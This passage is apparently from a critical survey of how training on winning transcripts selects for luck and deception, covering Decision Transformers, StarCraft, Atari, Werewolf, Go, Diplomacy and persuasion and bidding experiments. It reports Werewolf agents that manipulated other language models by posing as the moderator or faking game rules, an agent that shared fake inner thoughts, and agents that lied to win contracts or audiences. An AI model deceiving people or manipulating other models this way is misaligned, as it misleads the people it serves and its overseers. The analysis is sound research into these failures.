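If a developer keeps every attempt that returned at least 10, the training data contains 500 safe attempts and five gambles, and a model that imitates them averages 9.9. Keeping only the attempts that returned 100 leaves just the five gambles, so the model always gambles and averages 1, even though the selected transcripts average 100. Further rounds of selection cannot fix this, because there are no safe attempts left to select.

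The same problem arises in business, where people study the most successful firms in order to copy them. *Toward a normative theory of luck* argues that in some ranges higher performance indicates both more luck and lower expected merit, so the top performers can be poor examples to imitate.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem on Decision Transformers. These models train on all attempts, each labelled with its result, and are then prompted with a high result. A model that learned perfectly would respond by imitating the attempts that achieved that result. In one test, a safe action always scored 1, while a gamble scored 1 half the time but averaged −2.5. A model that perfectly imitates the attempts that scored 1 still gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

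Another experiment used the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the training data came from a player that mostly played optimally, and half from one that only stacked pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block. On a scale where 1 means winning every game and −1 means losing every game, the uncorrected method's best average score was 0.80 with a transformer and 0.24 with a simpler network. A corrected method reached 0.99 with either. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, the uncorrected transformer succeeded about 57% of the time and the corrected method 81%. Increasing the training data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not improve the uncorrected model.

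More data does not help because the problem is what the model imitates. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a requested result only if the result carries no information about chance events beyond what everything so far already provides. A win in a gambling game fails this condition because knowing that a gambler won reveals how the dice fell.

Their correction sorts attempts into groups by behaviour, and trains the grouping so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict chance events. It then labels each attempt with its group's average result, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings. Yang and colleagues object that it ignores randomness in the rewards themselves and can group two very different behaviours together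 because they have the same average result. Their alternative gives the model a learned description of how an attempt unfolds, with information about random rewards and events removed, and picks the description with the highest expected return. If a developer can rerun a game from the same position, averaging the results of several runs is a simpler way to reduce the influence of luck.

Outside chance doesn't affect a language model's solution to a math problem, because the words the model chooses fully determine the text. The model can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and training on that solution can teach it to repeat the fault. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran five rounds of filtered imitation on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each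 of 7,473 problems. One version of the training kept every solution with the right answer. Another also recomputed the arithmetic, looked for numbers that contradicted earlier steps, and rejected impossible quantities such as a negative number of people.

In the first round, 34% of the solutions with right answers failed the extra checks. Filtering by answer alone raised test accuracy from 80.5% to 86.6% by the third round, but accuracy then fell to 85.8%. Russo's theorem allows for this drop, because it assumes exact imitation and concerns success on the tasks used for selection. With the extra checks, accuracy reached 91.0% after five rounds and was still rising. On a separate set of harder problems, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 46.2% with filtering by answer alone and to 51.2% with the extra checks.

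The 34% is only a rough estimate of how many solutions were lucky, because the checks are also a proxy, though a better one than the answer alone. They allow errors in up to a fifth of the arithmetic and pass solutions in which the program finds no arithmetic to test. They also match quantities by name, so they can reject sound reasoning that reuses a name.

### Three strategies against a fixed opponent

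Imitating winners can go wrong even when luck isn't involved. Suppose a model plays a game of persuasion against an opponent that never changes, using one of three strategies in each game. Honest skilled play wins 50% of games, deceptive play wins 70%, and weak play wins 30%. At first, the model uses honest skilled play in 60% of games, deceptive play in 10%, and weak play in 30%. In each round, the developer keeps only the games the model won and trains it to imitate them exactly.

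For a one-step choice like this, applying the formula k times makes each strategy's share proportional to its starting share times the kth power of its win rate. Brun and Sun use this closed form in their proofs.

| Rounds | Honest skilled | Deceptive | Weak | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 46% |
| 1 | 65% | 15% | 20% | 49% |
| 2 | 66% | 22% | 12% | 52% |
| 3 | 64% | 29% | 7% | 54% |
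| 5 | 52% | 46% | 2% | 59% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% | under 0.1% | 67% |

Honest play gains share only while its 50% win rate is above the average, which it is at first because weak play lowers the average. After two rounds the average is above 50%, and each later round reduces the share of honest play as well as weak play. A developer who checked the share of honest play after two rounds would conclude that selecting winners encourages it.

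From the first round, however, the ratio of deceptive to honest games grows by a factor of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, every round, so deceptive games first outnumber honest ones in the sixth. Tracking that ratio would reveal the problem long before the honest share began to fall.

The win rate rises in every round and approaches 70%, the highest rate any of the three strategies can achieve. The theorems guarantee this result, but only for the proxy. If the developer's target is winning by honest skill, the share of games that meet it rises from 30% at the start to 33% after two rounds, then falls to 26% after five and 9% after ten.

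How quickly deception overtakes honest play depends on the invented numbers. If deception started at 0.1% instead of 10%, with honest play still starting at 60%, it would take about 19 rounds to overtake. If deception started at 10% but won only 52% of games, it would take about 46 rounds. A real opponent might also learn to spot lies, which would reduce the advantage of telling them. Experiments described later test whether models that compete for an audience's approval become more deceptive.

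Brun and Sun point out that filtered imitation is slower than standard optimisation methods, which can be an advantage because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour. A method that chose the strategy with the highest win rate would make the model entirely deceptive after one round. With filtered imitation, a developer has several rounds in which to compare the games with a gold measure.

Exact imitation never reduces a strategy's share to zero, and honest play still makes up 17% of games after ten rounds. If the developer could then identify and discard every deceptive win, a single round would bring honest play back above 99%. After 30 rounds, though, only about one game in 4,000 would be honest, so a pool of 1,000 games would probably contain none to imitate.

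## Experiments that train on the winners of games

Russo's guarantee assumes exact imitation, which takes a lot of data, and every filter discards some. A stricter filter therefore gives the model better examples but fewer of them, and experiments on games show that this trade can improve the model or make it worse.

### Fewer but better games in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate recordings of people playing it online. They kept games by players rated above 3500, the top 22%, on a scale similar to Elo that runs from 0 to about 7000. This left 1.4 million games, which gave 2.8 million examples, one for each side. They measured how often each model beat the strongest built-in bot that plays by the normal rules.

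| Training data | Examples | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| All players above 3500, then fine-tuning on wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Raising the cut-off from 3500 to 6000 improved the standard of play but also removed 98% of the examples, and keeping only wins halved what was left. The loss of data could therefore explain why training on better players' games gave worse results in the first three rows.

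In a separate experiment, training on a tenth of the examples worked almost as well as training on the full set, but using far fewer lowered the win rate sharply. The two filtered sets contain 2.3% and 1.2% of the examples, so a shortage of data probably explains much of the drop. The experiment on size used different training settings, so its results can't be subtracted directly from those in the table. Training on a random sample of 64,894 examples, with the same settings as for the filtered set, would have shown whether top players' games are better training data than the same number of ordinary ones.

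Fine-tuning comes closer to isolating the effect of data quality, because the model has already learned from the full set. It used a tenth as much training as the first stage, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since models of this kind had stopped improving by the end of the first stage. However, fine-tuning selected for both high ratings and wins, so the result doesn't show how much the wins contributed.

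Selecting winners may have contributed little. The online system matches players of similar strength, so about half of players win at every level, and the winner of a game between two beginners would lose to the loser of a professional game. For this reason, Mathieu and colleagues call the result of a game a weak learning signal. They also tried labelling each example as a win or a loss and then prompting the model for wins, which made no noticeable difference. They suggest that one cause is unpredictable opponents, the same problem of luck that affected Decision Transformers.

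The models also received each player's rating as an input during training, and the researchers set it to the maximum for the tests. Even the model trained on everyone was therefore imitating strong players, so filtering the training data by rating could add less. The researchers could train only one model per setting, so small differences are uncertain. Making the models choose their most likely moves more often raised the win rate of plain imitation from 84% to 88%, almost as much as fine-tuning did.

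### When the bot disagrees with other opponents

Win rate against the bot is itself a proxy for playing strength. The researchers used it for tuning because it was cheap, but they also had their six finished agents play one another. From those games they calculated Elo ratings and *robustness*, the lowest win rate against any reference opponent. (The paper's formula subtracts this from one, but the reported values only make sense without the subtraction.)

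| Agent | Win rate against the bot | Elo | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 98% | 1548 | 43% |
| Emphatic actor-critic | 97% | 1563 | 43% |
| MuZero with search | 95% | 1578 | 50% |
| Fine-tuned imitation | 95% | 1485 | 36% |
| MuZero without search | 92% | 1425 | 30% |
| Imitation | 88% | 1380 | 25% |

The two actor-critic agents started from imitation and then learned to prefer moves that led to wins. MuZero with search also imitates, but looks ahead before it moves. Ranking these three agents by win rate against the bot reverses their Elo order. The gaps between them are at most 30 Elo points, which predicts a win rate of only 54%, so the reversal may be chance. The two measures disagree more about fine-tuned imitation and MuZero with search. Both beat the bot 95% of the time, but their Elo ratings predict that MuZero would win 63% of games between them.

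Games against a bot that loses nearly every time can't separate strong agents, just as games against o3 gave little information about the models it nearly always beat. Results against the bot did rank the weaker agents correctly. All six agents were far below the final version of AlphaStar (Elo 2968 on this scale), an earlier StarCraft program that also learned by playing.

### Stricter filters in Atari games

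In an earlier experiment, strict filters mostly helped. For *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues collected 2,367 recordings, about 45 hours, of people playing five Atari games on a website. For each game, they trained models on all the recordings or on only the top 50%, 25% or 5% by final score. The table gives each model's average score over 100 games and the score from pressing buttons at random.

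| Training data | Space Invaders | Q*bert | Ms. Pac-Man | Video Pinball | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 125 | 146 | 250 | 8,823 | 7 |
| Top 50% | 90 | 127 | 308 | 11,216 | 4 |
| Top 25% | 127 | 179 | 271 | 24,351 | 22 |
| Top 5% | 144 | 545 | 418 | 17,775 | 36 |
| Random play | 156 | 162 | 211 | 30,368 | 0 |

The strictest filter, which kept the top 5% of recordings, produced the best model in four of the five games and nearly quadrupled the score in Q*bert. In Video Pinball, training on the top 25% worked better, perhaps because the top 5% contained only about 11 recordings. The mildest filter lowered the average score in three games, though only the drop in Space Invaders is clearly larger than chance would explain.

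Even with these gains, the models were very weak players. Random play scored higher than every trained model in Space Invaders and Video Pinball, and the best person in the Q*bert data scored 41,425, against 545 for the best model. The method also learned from the points scored during each game as well as from the human players' moves, so it wasn't pure imitation.

Filtering may have helped more with the Atari data because the quality of play varied so much. Scores in Q*bert ranged from 25 to 41,425, so the lower half contained a lot of bad play, whereas the StarCraft researchers had already removed the bottom 78% of players. An Atari score also always measures a player against the same program, while a StarCraft win depends on the opponent. Kurin and colleagues conclude that collecting expert play matters more than collecting a lot of unskilled play, but the StarCraft results show that this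 can fail when the expert play makes up only 2% of the data.

Both experiments tested the models only on the ability that the filter selected for, so they can show whether selection raises or lowers a model's score, but not what else it changes in the model.

### Training on Werewolf winners

Nadkarni, Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Sentient, trained models on the transcripts of Werewolf winners, then tested them on reasoning tasks unrelated to the game. The players were AI agents from a hackathon in San Francisco. The researchers date the hackathon to October 2024, but the organisers' schedule, *About*, lists the final on 9 November.

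The eight players in each game are two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer and a doctor. At night the wolves choose someone to kill, the seer learns one player's role, and the doctor protects one player. By day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone, and the moderator then reveals that player's role. The villagers, seer and doctor win together if they eliminate both wolves, and the wolves win if they become the majority. Wolves need skill at lying to win, and villagers need some skill at working out who is lying.

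The agents were programs that prompted a language model and processed its replies. Their win rates were a poor guide to how much reasoning they did. LisaAgent, which had the highest win rate, picked one of three prepared lines at random and used the language model only to improve the wording. PedroAgent, which passed the whole conversation to a model and asked for a response, won 44.1% of its games. JamesAgent, which kept notes, guessed every player's role and tracked accusations against itself, won 43.8%.

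Some agents tried to manipulate the other players' language models instead of outplaying them. One posed as the moderator and announced a points system that rewarded wolves for confessing. Another invented rules that told wolves to pose as villagers and pressed the real villagers, including the seer and doctor, to reveal their roles. A third pretended that the game had ended and a new one had begun. Nadkarni and colleagues do not report how often these agents won. But *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* describes an agent that said the moderator had made it a second seer. It came first in the preliminary tournament and fifth in the final. The team noticed that the top agents summarised other players' messages before passing them to a language model, which removed much of the deception. The winners' account, *Team 6 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, describes a similar defence.

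The researchers removed these manipulators, whom they call jailbreakers, before collecting over 1,000 games for training. Removing them addressed a side trait the researchers had noticed, but other forms of deception were harder to spot. *Team 1 submission* describes an agent that wrote fake inner thoughts and shared them to influence the other players. A model trained to imitate this agent's winning games would learn to write misleading reasoning. The researchers do not mention this tactic, and the filter they describe would not catch it.

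### Who sits in the winning seats

Even if nobody cheats, keeping the winners changes the mix of roles. The researchers' table covers eight agents with 1,124 games each, or 8,992 seats. Wolves filled 2,248 of them, which is 25%. But wolves won 65.3% of the time, while the average over all seats was 42.3%. By the formula for filtered imitation, their share of the winning seats is

25% × 65.3% / 42.3% = 38.6%,

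or 1,468 of 3,808. If a developer kept every winning transcript, the deceivers' share of the training data would therefore be about one and a half times their share of the pool. Nadkarni and colleagues do not report the make-up of their actual training set, so its share of wolves could be higher or lower.

Unlike the growth of deceptive play in the persuasion example, this shift would not compound over rounds, because the game assigns the roles and wolves would again hold a quarter of the seats in the next pool. The model also sees its role in the prompt, so it might learn to lie only when it is a wolf, though the experiment did not test this. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a different Werewolf model, argues that bluffing in a game is fundamentally different from real-world deception and that developers should keep such skills within games. That is a sensible aim, but it leaves open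 how far the skills spread.

Villagers, seers and doctors have 2,340 winning seats between them, exactly six for each of the 390 games their side won, so every player on that side counts as a winner. Even a villager who voted against the seer and died on the first night counts as a winner if the others found the wolves. The researchers acknowledge that winners can make bad moves and win by luck, and suggest labelling individual decisions instead.

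The mix of roles distorts comparisons between agents too. OttoAgent was a wolf in only 188 of its games, while the others were wolves in 270 to 310. Since wolves win more often, this lowered its overall win rate. To correct for it, one can calculate each agent's win rate in each role and then average the four rates by the number of seats in a normal game. OttoAgent won 72.3% of its games as a wolf, 45.1% as the seer, 33.3% as the doctor and 34.4% as a villager, so its standardised win rate is

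(2 × 72.3% + 45.1% + 33.3% + 4 × 34.4%) / 8 = 45.1%.

| Agent | Games as wolf | Win rate (rank) | Standardised win rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LisaAgent | 270 | 46.3% (1) | 46.7% (1) |
| KimAgent | 304 | 44.3% (2) | 43.7% (3) |
| PedroAgent | 298 | 44.1% (3) | 43.6% (4) |
| JamesAgent | 294 | 43.8% (4) | 43.4% (5) |
| OttoAgent | 188 | 42.2% (5) | 45.1% (2) |

OttoAgent moves from fifth place to second, and the three agents below the top five keep their places. A developer who trained on the top four agents by raw win rate would have left out OttoAgent because of the roles it was dealt. However, the standardised gap between second and fifth place is small enough to be due to chance. Every count in the researchers' table is even, so they may have counted each game twice. If so, there were only 562 games, and the ranking is less certain still.

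### What the Werewolf winners taught

An open model trained on the winners played Werewolf better than GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. For the reasoning tests, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the winners' transcripts and, as a control, another on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They report three tests as examples.

| Test | Original model | After ShareGPT | After Werewolf winners |
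|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning people to teams | 30.4% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Working out the order of seven objects | 41.6% | 41.2% | 46.4% |
| Spotting a humorous change to a name | 63.6% | 64.0% | 55.6% |

Scores rose on the two tests that involve deduction and fell on the third, which the researchers say depends on knowledge and common sense. The control barely changed any of the scores, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the differences.

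The evidence is weak, however. The scores are consistent with tests of 250 questions each. If so, the changes amount to 16 more, 12 more and 20 fewer correct answers, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The team test offers three options per question, and the original model did no better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing. The researchers also chose which tests to show.

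The experiment also has no control model trained on the losers' transcripts or on all players' transcripts. If such a model improved just as much, the benefit would come from training on Werewolf games and not from selecting winners. The results are compatible with Nadkarni and colleagues' hope that models learn better reasoning from winners, but the experiment does not test it.

Later work on other games gives better evidence that playing to win can improve reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) had language models play two-player games against versions of themselves that kept improving, and rewarded them for winning. Their scores on eight reasoning benchmarks rose by up to 10%, a larger gain than from fine-tuning on 25,000 transcripts of expert play. One possible reason is that a trick stops working once the opponent learns to counter it, whereas a fixed set of winning transcripts keeps every trick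 that once worked.

According to *Stratagem* (2026), rewarding only the final result teaches rules of thumb that work in only one game. The paper's method gives more weight to games in which the model reasons in ways that should transfer to other tasks. This adds a second proxy, because the method needs a way to judge which reasoning will transfer.

Winning has also become a standard for evaluation. *Beyond Survival* (2025) tests models on more than 100 hours of human Werewolf games and treats the winning side's choices as the correct answers. A model therefore loses marks for disagreeing with a lucky winner, even if the model's choice was better.

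*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses a design that avoids some of these problems. The model under test controls all the good-side players, and fixed models play the wolves. The original and trained models play matched pairs of games against the same opponents, so neither the mix of roles nor the strength of the wolves can favour one model. People then judge the complete games without knowing which model played, which gives the researchers a check on the quality of play that doesn't depend on who won.

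### Beating a champion without playing well

The Werewolf agent that claimed to be a second seer did best against opponents who read its messages unfiltered. The board game Go has a much more extreme example of a strategy that works against only some opponents.

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. The first adversary got KataGo to pass, ending the game, while KataGo was behind on points under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead.

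The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. This adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so a rating based only on games against KataGo would rank the adversary with that win rate as the strongest player in the world. A developer who selected training data by wins against KataGo would keep nearly all of this adversary's games, and a model that imitated them would learn very little about Go.

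One response is to add the known trick to the champion's training. KataGo's developer did this by starting some of its practice games from positions based on the ring attack, and the improved program never lost to the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries that beat the improved program, one of which won 91% of games with an unrelated trick.

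They then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. The final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time if it looked ahead a little. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the training gave partial protection. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78% of games to another version of the ring attack.

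Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face the positions that would expose its mistakes. Removing known cheats from a pool of winning transcripts has a similar limit, because it leaves in the tricks nobody has found yet.

### Winning among copies of oneself

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and need one another's help to advance. Researchers often study a version without messages, in which players cooperate only through their moves. For example, one player's army can support another's attack, but the support works only if the two players' orders match exactly.

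*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, but an agent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

The researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, an older agent trained on human games, in the seven-player game, where equally good players average 14.3%. A single SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored 1.1%, and a single DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%. The first result alone would make DORA look much better, but both scores are below average because each agent does well when most of the others play as it does.

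The same thing happened between two versions of DORA that were trained identically except for the random starting point. One scored 7.5% when it played against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% when they switched places. The researchers attribute this to Diplomacy having many workable conventions for cooperating, of which self-play settles on one. If so, a high win rate partly measures how well a player fits the group's convention.

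In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) later tested this with people in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. A retrained DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. An agent called Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and ranked first. It had also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for moving too far from a model of how people play.

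With 50 games per agent, the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus-High is better than the best humans, though its lead over DORA is probably real. Three expert players, who didn't know which agent was which, also judged the agents by the quality of their moves. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

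## Experiments that train on messages an audience prefers

The rules of a game determine who wins, but when a model writes advertisements or campaign speeches, it wins if an audience prefers its message. The audience may be unable to tell whether the message is true. The three-strategy example assumed that deception wins more often than honesty. Experiments with audiences can test whether training models on winning messages makes them more deceptive.

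### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks. In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch from an Amazon electronics product's description. In the election task, it wrote a short speech from a US congressional candidate's biography. In the social-media task, it wrote a post from a news article. The instructions always required it to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

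The model wrote two messages for each training source, and 20 simulated audience members each chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short biographies of fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In a single round of filtered imitation, El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. In a variant called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

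They measured success by having the trained and untrained models compete before the simulated audience, and harm by asking GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about each message. A sales pitch counted as misrepresentation if it involved conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. A speech or post counted as disinformation if it introduced any number missing from the source, and a speech counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back". Unsafe encouragement meant promoting dangerous or illegal acts. These measures are rough proxies too. For example, the disinformation test misses invented quotations and may flag a post that correctly adds up two figures from the article.

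The table gives the share of messages with each harm, followed in brackets by the trained model's win rate against the untrained one.

| Harm | Model | Before training | After filtered imitation | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (50.1%) | 1.27% (50.5%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (56.3%) | 2.60% (55.9%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (52.4%) | 7.23% (53.0%) |
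| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (54.2%) | 6.41% (54.9%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (52.4%) | 29.87% (53.0%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (54.2%) | 24.97% (54.9%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (55.4%) | 4.79% (57.5%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (52.8%) | 5.53% (52.4%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (55.4%) | 1.86% (57.5%) |
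| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (52.8%) | 1.37% (52.4%) |

Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the increases were small. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a relative increase of 57% but only about five more pitches in 1,024. If one treats the messages as independent samples, only the increase in Qwen's social-media disinformation, from 17 posts to 41 or 49, is clearly larger than chance would explain. The paper's standard deviations don't measure this chance variation, because they come from asking GPT-4o the same questions three times, not from retraining the models.

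Harm fell in the two remaining comparisons. Llama's rate of social-media disinformation dropped from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, even as its posts became more popular. Qwen's rate started much lower and rose to 4.79%, so the two models finished close together. The audience may have favoured a style of post in which invented numbers were more common than in Qwen's original posts but less common than in Llama's.

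### The headline figures

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. Filtered imitation raised the win rate by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised the win rate by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%. The "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3% instead of 50% when the audience had to choose one of two pitches, so it doesn't show that people would buy more overall.

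For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from two different models. Llama trained with text feedback had the 4.9% gain, with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. Qwen trained with filtered imitation had the increases in disinformation and populism that the abstract reports, but its vote share rose by only 2.4 points. The abstract's social-media figures (7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour) all come from Qwen trained with text feedback.

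The mismatches obscure how weakly success and harm are related, though they don't consistently exaggerate the harm. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts gained popularity while their disinformation fell. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in 8 of 10 cases, but each case has at most three data points because each model has only two trained versions to compare with the original.

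### Did deception win the contests?

Misrepresentation explains very little of the gain in sales. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each extra pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would add only 0.32 points to the win rate, which actually rose by 5.9 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too vague for GPT-4o to count. For example, one trained model described a watch case as made from "high-quality materials", and another said it was silicone, which the product description did not mention.

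Qwen's social-media disinformation grew too much for selection alone to explain easily. When half of all messages pass the filter, one round of exact imitation can at most double the share of any trait. After filtered imitation, the share of Qwen's posts with invented numbers was 2.4 times its original level. Chance could account for the excess over two, since the model wrote only 17 such posts before fine-tuning. But even a doubling would require posts with invented numbers to win every comparison against posts without them. More likely, fine-tuning itself made the model less careful, whichever messages it learned from. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

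El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populism rose in all eight comparisons. With text feedback, for example, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Election disinformation hardly changed on average, unsafe encouragement fell slightly, and social-media disinformation fell in three of four cases. Overall, harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, so the side effects depended on which audience the model was trained to please.

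### What the human checks cover

El and Zou tested one of the sales results on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence somewhat, because the test treats all 925 choices as independent even though they concern only 49 pairs of descriptions.

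This result supports using the simulated audience to predict which pitches people prefer, but it doesn't test whether the preferred pitches were deceptive. At the measured rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 descriptions from the trained model would contain misrepresentation. The experiment also doesn't show how training on real customers' choices would affect a model, because nobody trained one on the participants' choices.

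A separate check compared GPT-4o's harm labels with human labels on 20 messages for each type of harm. The labels matched on 18 of the 20 for four of the types and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That is good agreement, but 20 messages per type are too few to detect an error rate of 1%, and several of the measured harms appear in only 1% or 2% of messages.

### Bidding agents that rewrite their own instructions

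Selection can also change a model's behaviour without changing the model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own true costs and abilities, but the client saw only what the agents said. In one example, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly offer what the client wants, so both have a reason to lie.

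After one session of five rounds, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its instructions. The researchers trained no weights and allowed only one revision. GPT-4o played the client and also audited the agents by comparing their statements with their true abilities. The table shows the results when the original instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception.

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood | False claims per session |
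|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% | 3.1 → 3.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 3.0 → 3.4 |

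The agents already made false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, although the paper describes deception as emerging spontaneously. False claims then rose by 0.3 per session, while the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%. The increase in deception seems too small to explain such a large gain, so the agents probably also learned to make better offers or more convincing false ones.

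The comparison also has problems. The "before" figures are identical to those for a format in which each bidder sends a single proposal, so if the "after" figures come from longer sessions, some of the improvement may reflect the change of format. The single-proposal figures are also hard to explain. The two bidders together won at most 12% of sessions, although the client was instructed to name a winner. With one proposal per session, the share of sessions containing a falsehood should equal the share of turns containing one, but for Qwen they are 88% and 52%.

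Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision. They advised one group of agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. They encouraged another group to deceive. These tests used only 10 scenarios and three models, and the agents' original instructions allowed deception.

With the honesty advice, Gemini won every session, so a high win rate did not require encouragement to lie. But its bids still contained falsehoods in about 40% of turns, compared with 82% after unguided revision, and the number of false claims per session rose from about 3.7 to more than five. The agents seem to have made more false claims in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as greater rhetorical effort, although by their own definition the number counts deceptive claims.

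The researchers then tested the revised instructions on nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after encouragement to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after the honesty advice. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better and call it an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rival can displace once it is common, but one revision of one agent's instructions cannot establish that kind of stability. The client also never checked claims or remembered broken promises, and doing either might make lying less effective.

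Later experiments trained the models' weights on similar tasks. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had buyer and seller agents bargain over groceries, sometimes with only one side knowing the other's price limit. The better-informed agents were misleading even before training, scoring 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale where 0 is outright lying and 2 is withholding information without lying. Despite this, the less-informed side usually got the better deal. Reinforcement learning on profit then made the agents better bargainers and less honest.

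The effect can be much smaller. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model's deception rate was 21% before training, 23% to 25% after training toward business goals, and 17% to 18% after training toward honesty. The margin of error for the honesty training runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 14, so that training may have had no effect.

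### Users who reward bad advice

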